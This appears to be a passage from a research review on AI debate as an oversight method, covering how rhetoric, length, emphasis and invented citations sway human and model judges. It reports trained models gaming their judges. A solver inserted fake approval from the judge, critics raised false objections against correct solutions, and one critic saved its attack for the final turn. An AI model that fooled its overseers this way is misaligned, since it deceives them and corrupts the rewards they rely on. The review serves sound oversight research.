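Other experiments suggest that an opponent limits the damage from a misleading argument, but they don't isolate the effect of style. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the language models GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B also judged claims about COVID-19 and climate. Both models lost a lot of accuracy when a lone consultant argued for the wrong answer. Their accuracy was steadier with two debaters, though a good consultant could help them more than a debate did. The opponent supplied a different answer and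 its own evidence, and either could explain the steadier accuracy.

In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues told both debaters to use persuasive rhetoric as well as logic, and to answer each other's criticisms over three rounds. Debate still improved people's judgments, but not those of weaker AI models. This is some evidence that rhetoric on both sides does not cancel the benefit of debate for people. Because both debaters had the same instructions, the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one side uses rhetoric.

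Kenton and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of a reply, in their work on RLAIF with mathematics problems. They weakened the judge so that it had to rely more on the debaters. When the critic spoke last, it easily swayed this judge. When the solver could reply, the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the standard judge was without the reply. The standard judge gained nothing from the extra turn. But the solver's replies also used bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic. The weakened judge seemed to attend to the mathematics, but we can't tell how much of its improvement came from the solver's arguments and how much from the solver's emphasis.

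More discussion can also spread a cue's influence. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) finds that discussion made judgments less robust in ChatEval, a system in which several language models discuss an answer before judging it. The paper suggests that a model with a more dominant tone can persuade the others of a plausible fallacy, or that the group builds its discussion around the first persuasive argument. These explanations rest on selected cases, and ChatEval's models are judges talking to one another, not debaters with opposing answers. The explanations would apply to a debate if the opponent kept the judge's attention on the misleading point by spending its speeches answering it.

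An experimenter could measure the effect of replying to a cue by reusing the detective debates with two versions of the opponent's rebuttal, one written before the cue was added and one written in response to it. If verdicts are fairly evenly split, about 1,060 judges would be enough to detect a reply that eliminated the 8.6-point shift, and about 4,200 to detect one that halved it. Half of the replies to the cue should come from the side with the wrong answer, because letting debaters object to each other's style helps only if the objections work better for the side that is right.

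## Does training debaters to win teach them to use these features?

The debaters in the detective experiment followed fixed instructions and were not rewarded for winning. In training, each verdict makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever helped it win, including any cue that swayed the judge.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose a critic writes emphatically in 10% of its speeches, and wins 55% of those debates and 50% of the others. In a simple model of reinforcement learning, each training step multiplies the odds of an emphatic speech by e^(ηd), where d is the difference in win rate and η is how strongly one step changes the critic. If η is 1 and d is 0.05, half of the critic's speeches are emphatic after 44 steps and 90% are after 88. If d is only 0.01, the same changes take 220 and 440 steps, so the size of the bias mostly affects how fast the habit spreads. In practice, the randomness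 of training could hide a very small bias, and an opponent that learned to expose the habit would reduce d.

Most debate experiments use a frozen judge, whose weights don't change during training, so it responds to exaggerated critiques the same way throughout. People, by contrast, can become wary, as the quiz takers in the study by Liu, Salvi and colleagues did after Claude misled them.

A judge's weaknesses also tend to be the same from one question to the next. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of their mathematics problems. When they rewarded it using the true answers, it did much better on the problems it had practiced than on new ones. This gap was far smaller when a language-model judge determined the reward. They attribute the difference to mathematical skills being more specific to each question, while a way of fooling the judge works on most of them. A system may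 therefore apply a habit it learned on a few questions to all of them.

### Earlier results

The first warnings came from training without an opponent. Kenton and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human feedback can reward answers that are convincing but factually flawed. The human evaluators in that study missed false content.

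*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen and colleagues (2024), reports the more encouraging result stated in its title. They trained debaters on multiple-choice questions about stories and assigned them the wrong answer half the time. This design can show that training debaters leads to better verdicts, but not that it makes a system's own answers more accurate, because the debaters didn't choose their answers.

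### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics and let it choose its own answer. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the frozen judge. Working alone, the judge solved 67% of the held-out problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The same model played both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. Both could reason privately before writing. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. Solutions had no word limit. The judge had instructions to ignore persuasive language.

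Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which the judge rewarded the solver and there was no critic. They also trained a solver on the true answers to estimate the best result a perfect judge could produce.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, solver alone | 3 | 0.726 |
| Judge, solver and critic | 4 | 0.747 |
| True answers | 1 | 0.773 |

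Debate therefore recovered 0.021 of the 0.047 difference between the baseline and the true answers, or 45%. That percentage is uncertain, partly because it depends on a single run with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than the baseline's, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

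After the peak, the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, but accuracy under debate stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2-point difference, because developers can't tell when to stop training when true answers are unavailable.

To measure how well the judge told right solutions from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

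MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepted, TN is the number of wrong ones it rejected, FP is the number of wrong ones it accepted, and FN is the number of right ones it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that accepted nearly everything would score close to 0, even if most of the solutions were right. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

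The baseline solver learned to insert praise for its own solutions, written as if it came from the judge or from a critic, although no critic was present. About 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one published example, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The solver assumes that the last letter arrives just after the one before it is typed, and gets 128. The correct answer is 704, because the last letter could arrive later or could already be finished. The solver also writes that the critic "can't find flaws" and calls the problem an "Easy win", and the judge accepts the solution. Both kinds of weakness contributed, since the mathematics is wrong and the invented approval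 is an authority cue like those in the experiments of Hwang and colleagues.

With a critic present, the solver did not develop this habit, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and to quibble about the wording of problems, which rarely worked. Early in training the critic often admitted that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, even when its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them.

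The critic's phrasing did not indicate whether an objection was sound. In one example, the critic claimed a "single, outcome-changing error" and correctly showed that the solver had used a value the variables could never reach. In another, it falsely claimed the same kind of error in a correct solution. The judge checked the algebra and ruled correctly both times.

### What the word limit changed

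In preliminary runs with no word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques over time and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's verbosity bias. They add in a summary of the work that the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic nearly always wins, the solver earns almost nothing whether its answer is right or wrong, so it can no longer learn mathematics from its reward.

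Of the experiments in these studies, the word limit comes closest to removing a presentation effect from training. It restricts one feature of the critic's speech, its length. With the limit, training reached the best peak that the judge's rewards produced, whereas without it training collapsed. A preference for length is also plausible for this judge, because Soumik found that the closely related Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred longer answers.

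But a word limit removes arguments as well as padding. A critic with unlimited space can raise ten false objections instead of one, and the judge may be swayed by the number of objections rather than the length of the text. The preliminary runs have no published figures and may have differed from the later ones in other ways. Kenton and colleagues also suggest that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before writing its attack, and a word limit would weaken that advantage too.

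Two more runs could separate these explanations. In one, the critic could write 500 words but raise only one objection. In the other, it could raise any number of objections in 100 words. The critic should dominate the first run if length itself sways the judge, and the second if the number of objections does.

The exact limit seems to matter little between 50 and 150 words, since the runs had similar peaks. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable. Under these limits, the critic still used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Accuracy held up anyway, so emphasis was probably less harmful than length in this experiment.

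A critic may need more than the 150 words allowed to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players, and they want less crude restrictions. The critic's style is less of a concern because developers would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. However, the solver and the critic are the same model, so a habit rewarded in one role could spread to the other.

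Restricting presentation does not always help. In another test without a critic, Kenton and colleagues made the solver write its solutions as short numbered steps, which should have made them easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. They suspect that following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

### Critics that won with false objections

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained the language model Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems. The critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, condemning solutions in harsh, emotive terms whether or not they were right. When it had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The weaker of the two judges, Llama-3.1-8B,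 increasingly rejected correct solutions.

This critic used both false content and a forceful style to claim that complete solutions were incomplete. Llama-3.1-8B had hardly reacted to emotional wording when Xu and colleagues added it to finished answers, so either the false claims had most of the effect or training produced a kind of emphasis that the earlier test didn't cover. A researcher could find out which by rewriting the trained critic's objections in a neutral tone and testing the same judge again.

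The solver's accuracy kept rising even as the judge got worse. This is possible because the solver's incentive to be right depends on how much more often the judge accepts correct solutions than wrong ones. Suppose three-quarters of the solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right 82.5% of the time, and a correct solution has a 50-point advantage. A harsh critic might lower those acceptance rates to 40% and 10%. The judge would then be right only 52.5% of the time, but a correct solution would still have a 30-point advantage.

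A cue that makes the judge harsher toward every solution can make its verdicts unreliable without stopping the solver from learning. This matters when developers use the verdicts directly, for example to decide whether to trust an answer. The unlimited critics at DeepMind may have pushed the judge's acceptance rates for both correct and incorrect solutions close to zero, which would also remove the solver's incentive to be correct.

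### Choosing the best of many speeches

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the same pressure in 2026 without training a model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that each solution was right. The researchers then calculated each solution's chance of winning if the solver drew n of its solutions at random and kept the one the judge rated highest. The top-rated solution of the 50 has a 2% chance of being chosen when n is 1, 18% when n is 10 and 33% when n is 20. If a cue caused its high rating, increasing n makes that cue more common among the chosen solutions.

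Without a critic, heavier selection on programming problems raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy. On visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic corrected the problem on programming questions and on formal proofs, even when the critic's speeches were ordinary samples. Selecting the most damaging critiques added no clear gain, but with only 28 questions, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

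In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, debate with a critic that did not learn was no better than the baseline, which suggests that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The results may differ because choosing among 10 or 20 samples is much weaker than training. This selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't form a habit that sways the judge on every question, and a presentation feature would spread through such a habit.

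Critiques with numerical counterexamples moved Arcadia's judges most. In one case, a program used a wrong formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point on a star-shaped network. A weak critique tried several small cases and concluded that the formula was right in each, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique tested a star with two branches of one step each and claimed that the true answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the judge's probability fell to zero.

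The true answer is 5. The walk takes one step to reach the first end, one to return, and three more on average to reach the other end. The formula is wrong, so the judge reached the right verdict, but it relied on false content, a number that looked like the result of a calculation. A judge that did the sum would have caught the error. The same error could lead a judge to reject a correct program.

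### Wrong answers without a stylistic trick

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives the clearest case of a judge accepting false content. Small Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems and judged their own answers, and training favored the answers they had accepted. Zhou told the models to answer without reasoning first, which kept their accuracy low. A hidden check against the true answers measured that accuracy.

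For the main model, training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge accepted 65% of wrong answers before training and 91% afterwards. In the earlier formula, a − b fell from 31 points to 6, so after training, being right barely raised the model's chance of acceptance. When Zhou instead rewarded the model for matching the true answers, the judge's errors did not increase.

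The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average, so the model had not won through length. They were neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. They also fooled judges that had played no part in training. A panel of three judges from different companies accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though a single rejection was enough to block one. In a repeat with the Gemma model, three of five runs showed the same failure, but their answers grew longer, so length may have contributed there.

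The size of the failure depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model's accuracy is A, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy is

(1 − A) × b − A × (1 − a)

which can't be larger than 1 − A. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy was 84% and the gap was only 9 points. The 94% acceptance rate therefore describes a model working near the limit of its ability.

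These judges had no opponent to point out the errors, so the result shows what a critic in a debate would have to prevent. Zhou found a remedy that needs no critic: making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one offered. On a sample of 128 problems, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, compared with 72% when the prompt only told the judge to recompute the answer. The judge could solve 93% of these problems when allowed to reason. On programming problems, the remedy made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy therefore helps least on the hard questions that debate is meant for.

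## Which effects are large enough to change debate outcomes?

A cue that moves 9 verdicts in 100 matters much more if debate makes judges 10 points more accurate than if it makes them 30 points more accurate. In experiments since 2024, debate has raised judges' accuracy by up to 28 points and sometimes lowered it. The result depends mostly on what the judge already knew and what the researchers compared debate with.

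### What debate adds

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest gain, from debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued for opposing answers over three rounds, each writing at most 150 words per round, and software checked their quotations. Without help, people chose the right answer 60% of the time and model judges 48%. Debate raised this to 88% for people and 76% for models, while consultancy raised it to only 78% and 54%. A model judge that read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time, so debate gave model judges about 60% of the accuracy gain they would get from reading the story.

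The human result comes from 21 judges answering 47 questions. The judges without help saw a different batch of 24 questions, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the 28-point gain.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges who lack ability as well as those who lack information. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated on nine tasks, and four models of different strength judged. On the three tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering alone. Judges did best on these tasks when they could read the article. On five text tasks with nothing hidden, including mathematics and logic, only GPT-3.5 improved significantly (p = 0.037). Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, did worse with debate than without it.

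In the COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 points, to 70.1%. Much of the benefit of having an opponent was that it kept judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who began with the right answer, only 39.5% kept it after a consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with about 87% after a debate.

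Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. They balanced the judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Consultancy made no reliable difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

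The 16-point gain is less certain than it looks. It reflects a rise from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 judges. This group started about 10 points below the consultancy group, so some of its improvement may have been a return to a more typical level. Two other groups in the same study gained 11.0 and 3.8 points after a debate, before they discussed the question with other judges. Together, the three groups went from about 48.5% to 58.6% correct, a gain of 10 points.

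Debate gave the model judges no consistent benefit. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models had already learned the relevant facts in training, so the debate added little. Debate helped some models more when a prompt first gave them a true or a false belief about the topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve.

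### Setting a cue against a gain

If d is the verdict shift and q is now the share of debates in which the cue is on the wrong side, the earlier formula for the change in accuracy becomes

d × (1 − 2q)

The human judges in the detective debates shifted 8.6 points toward the side with the planted technique. If a cue of that size were always on the wrong side (q = 1), accuracy would fall by 8.6 points, about half of the 16-point gain. The loss would be 5.2 points at q = 0.8, 1.7 at q = 0.6, and zero at q = 0.5.

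The formula covers only debates in which one side uses the cue and the other doesn't. There is little evidence on how often this happens, but the COVID-19 experiment allows a rough estimate. Two language models labeled the persuasion strategies in its transcripts. For mainstream judges, they found the "Harm" strategy on 10% of claims when the consultant argued for the wrong answer and 5% when it argued for the right one. If two debaters used it independently at these rates, it would appear only on the wrong side in 9.5% of debates and only on the right side in 4.5%. Even if it shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, it would lower average accuracy by only about 0.4 points.

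The 8.6-point shift comes from detective stories that judges solved about half the time, and the 16-point gain comes from scientific claims about which many judges were initially wrong, so comparing them gives only an order of magnitude. The confidence interval for the shift is 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the cue could cancel anything from a fifth to almost nine-tenths of the gain. Carro and colleagues also told both debaters to use rhetoric, so the 57.6% may already include some of the effects of rhetoric.

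A cue also changes fewer verdicts when judges are more certain of the answer. In the detective debates, the cue shifted verdicts by 0.366 in log-odds. If it shifted them equally in the other experiments, and always toward the wrong side, accuracy would fall from 57.6% to 48.5% on the scientific claims, from 70.1% to 61.9% on the COVID-19 claims, and from 88% to 83.6% on the hidden stories. This would cancel more than half of the gain on the scientific claims, all of it on the COVID-19 claims, and about a sixth of it on the hidden stories. These estimated losses are probably a little too high, because the calculation treats all verdicts in an experiment as equally close.

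### The effects side by side

The first five rows of the table show how much debate changed accuracy compared with the judge's unaided answers. The remaining rows show verdict shifts, where a negative number means judges moved away from the side with the cue.

| Effect | Year | Judge | Points | Content held fixed? | Could the opponent reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 2024 | People | +28 | Not applicable | Yes |
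| Debate, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | 2024 | Model | +28 | Not applicable | Yes |
| Debate, COVID-19 claims (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*) | 2025 | People | +7 | Not applicable | Yes |
| Debate, scientific claims (Carro and colleagues) | 2026 | People | +16 | Not applicable | Yes |
| Debate, scientific claims (Carro and colleagues) | 2026 | Models with no assigned belief | −25 to +6 | Not applicable | Yes |
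| Four rhetorical techniques (Liu and colleagues) | 2026 | People | +8.6 | Partly | No |
| Jargon alone (Liu and colleagues) | 2026 | People | +7.2, could be zero | Yes | No |
| Speaking first in a detective debate (Liu and colleagues) | 2026 | People | +11 | No, stories differed | Only to a summary |
| Ten extra words (Parrish and colleagues) | 2022 | People | +1.2 | No | No |
| Words such as "definitely" (Liu, Salvi and colleagues) | 2025 | People | About +1.4 | No | No |
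| Headings and lists (Soumik) | 2025 | Models | +5 to +38 | Mostly | No |
| Padding (Lukassen and colleagues) | 2026 | Models | −6.5 | Mostly | No |
| Invented citation (Lukassen and colleagues) | 2026 | Models | −29 | Apart from the citation | No |
| Emotional tone (Lukassen and colleagues) | 2026 | Models | About −34 | Uncertain | No |
| Order of two finished answers (Lukassen and colleagues) | 2026 | Models | 3 or less | Yes | No |
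| Speaking second in a sequential debate (Carro and colleagues' earlier study) | 2025 | Model | +6 or more in five of six pairings | No, openers chose sides | Yes |

The figures for extra words and for "definitely" are correlations, and the "definitely" figure is a share of an AI persuader's lead over human persuaders. The shift for headings and lists is half of Soumik's preference score, assuming that judges would otherwise have split evenly. The four figures from Lukassen and colleagues are for typical 2026 language models.

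The effects on models are often much larger than those on people, but they were measured under different conditions. Model judges compared finished answers, both of which were correct in the tone test, while human judges read whole debates in which one side was wrong. No experiment in the table measured how far a planted cue shifts verdicts when the opponent can object to it. Speaking order is the only effect measured in a debate with live replies.

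Whether any of these effects changes debate outcomes depends on whether "outcome" means the judge's average accuracy, the verdict in a particular case, or the behavior that training rewards.

### Average accuracy

For human judges, the 8.6-point cue would have to be on the wrong side in about 90% of debates to cancel the 6.9-point gain on the COVID-19 claims. Jargon might have a similar effect, but the estimate is too uncertain to tell. The effects of emphatic words or a few extra words are too small to cancel these gains, though the effect of a large difference in length could add up.

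A pilot experiment by Khan and colleagues fits the prediction that cues do little harm when both debaters share them equally. People judged debates with arguments of 80 to 110 words in one condition and 300 to 350 in another. Both debaters had the same limit, so length favored neither side. Across all the human experiments with GPT-4 models, accuracy in debates without judge questions stayed between 86% and 92%.

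Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates, so removing every stylistic effect could raise their accuracy by at most about 12 points. The researchers reviewed these errors and attributed 67% to the honest debater choosing its quotations badly and a quarter to inattention by the judge. They had no category for style, but a judge might miss an argument because the other side's was more engaging.

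For model judges, invented citations and emotional tone had larger effects than the largest gain that Carro and colleagues found. If the correct side had the citations in 60% of debates, a 29-point shift away from the side with citations would lower accuracy by about 6 points, as much as debate added for GPT-5.2. This would matter only if judges also distrusted real citations, which nobody has tested. Padding would lower accuracy as much only if the correct side used it in almost every debate.

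The order of the answers probably doesn't matter for average accuracy. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that judges often preferred one position, more so in debates than in other protocols. But presenting the answers in both orders did not significantly change average accuracy, because the correct answer was equally likely to be in either position. They also found no significant difference between simultaneous and sequential speeches.

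### Individual verdicts

A cue that appears equally often on the correct and incorrect sides still changes individual verdicts. If it shifts verdicts by 8.6 points, at least 8.6 in 100 differ from what the judge would have decided without it, even if the errors cancel on average. This matters to someone using a single debate to decide whether to approve a drug or trust a piece of code.

Debate also changes many verdicts in both directions. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges with mainstream beliefs changed their answer in 24% of debates. About 15 verdicts in 100 changed from wrong to right, and nearly 9 from right to wrong. The net gain was 7 points, less than a third of the share of verdicts that changed.

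A cue matters for individual verdicts if it changes more of them than chance does. Among the 2026 language models, emotional tone and invented citations clearly meet this threshold, as does padding when it is added to the better answer. Answer order barely meets it. For people, the pooled rhetorical effect is probably real, but none of the four techniques meets the threshold on its own.

Judges' stated confidence can identify some of the vulnerable verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. If overall accuracy was 88%, the discarded verdicts were right only about 77% of the time. Carro and colleagues found the same pattern. Accuracy was 61.3% for all verdicts and 74.0% for those with at least 75% confidence.

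In the detective debates, by contrast, judges who were very confident were right less than half the time. Confidence may be a useful guide only when the debate gives the judge enough evidence. When a judge has little evidence, a cue can create confidence as well as change the verdict. Khan and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo, as a judge, sometimes reversed its verdict when the two answers were swapped but remained more than 98% confident.

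### What training rewards

Training can reward debaters for using a cue that doesn't affect the judge's average accuracy. One way to gauge this incentive is to compare it with the reward for being right. If the judge is right in a fraction a of debates, a debater with the right answer wins with probability a and one with the wrong answer wins with probability 1 − a, so being right raises the chance of winning by 2a − 1.

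When judges are 88% accurate, as people were on the hidden stories, having the right answer raises a debater's chance of winning by 76 percentage points. The advantage falls to 40 points at 70.1% accuracy and 15 points at 57.6%. It was almost zero in the plain detective debates, where judges were right about half the time. A cue that adds 8.6 points is small compared with the 76-point advantage but more than half the size of the 15-point one. In the plain detective debates, it would affect the outcome more than having the right answer.

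A debater has to choose between being right and using the cue only when space is limited. Under a word limit, such as the one that kept training stable in the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, words used for emphasis leave less room for evidence.

An advocate that chooses its own answer has even less incentive to be right when nobody opposes it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) let a consultant argue for the answer it believed, and judges were about equally convinced whether or not that answer was correct. Being right therefore added almost nothing to the consultant's reward, so any cue that swayed the judge could dominate it. When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught wrong choices much more often.

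Training can reward only cues that a debater controls, which excludes speaking order when the protocol assigns it. The human result suggests that training on people's verdicts would encourage extra reasons, repeated questions, jargon or fallacies, but it doesn't show which. Training on the verdicts of 2025 model judges would probably encourage headings and lists. Training on those of 2026 model judges would discourage padding, emotion and invented citations. Learning to write concisely and calmly would do little harm, but learning to leave out real sources would do more.

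### Does persuasive skill favor the truth?

Khan and colleagues argue that training debaters to win could make verdicts more accurate. They ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different methods for choosing persuasive arguments. One method, best-of-N, generates several arguments and keeps the one that a preference model expects to persuade the judge. They then rated the debaters with the Elo system from chess, in which the probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

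1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate in debates between stronger debaters. Better consultants, however, were more persuasive mainly when defending wrong answers, and they made the judge less accurate.

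A shift of 8.6 percentage points from an even chance of winning equals about 60 Elo points. That is nearly the gap between a version of Claude 2.1 that chose from 4 arguments (79 points) and GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 (141 points). Using a rhetorical technique could therefore help a debater roughly as much as switching to a stronger model, though the shift comes from human judges and the ratings from model judges.

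The human evidence gives Khan's argument some support, though only roughly. Human judges were less accurate when the weaker Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 debated than when GPT-4-Turbo did. But they were about equally accurate with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, even though the two models' ratings were 139 points apart. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

A broader 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues gave weaker support. It rated five debaters across several kinds of task. All five did better when they argued for the correct answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. Stronger debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, but made little difference on other text tasks. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments raised a debater's rating without significantly improving the accuracy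 of verdicts.

Khan's tournament result is also limited as a measure of presentation effects, because the debaters' skill consisted partly of finding good evidence. In early experiments, GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of debaters rose as their word limit increased from 100 to 200 to 300. The researchers couldn't tell whether their methods produced better arguments or just longer ones, so they asked for about 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. Within those limits, the stronger debaters used longer and more accurate quotations, and the weaker ones were more likely to invent them.

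Skill at searching the story should help the correct side more, because more passages support the correct answer. Suppose the evidence gives the correct side a lead of 0.3 in log-odds, or a 57% chance of winning. If better searching adds 0.8 to the correct side's case and 0.4 to the other's, the lead rises to 0.7 and the chance to 67%. Both sides can use jargon or confident wording equally. If it adds 0.37 to each case, the lead stays at 0.3 and the verdict is no more accurate. Clear wording could be an exception, since it may help the judge take in more of the evidence, which would favor the side that has more of it.

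Another test by Khan and colleagues supports this distinction. The model judge's verdicts were much more accurate when debaters could give it only quotations than when they could also add arguments, and least accurate when they could give it only arguments. In these debates, arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one, presumably because a debater can use them to invent a different story.

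The true side's advantage may also depend on the debaters' earlier training. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when defending a wrong answer, so they chose more plausible wrong answers and changed the prompts to reduce this. They and Kenton and colleagues note that developers had already trained these models to be honest. A debater that learns to lie well might narrow the gap, and selecting from 16 arguments pushes a debater toward this much less than training does. The 2024 self-play experiment still found that trained debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but it used stories with quotable evidence, where skill is most likely to favor the truth.
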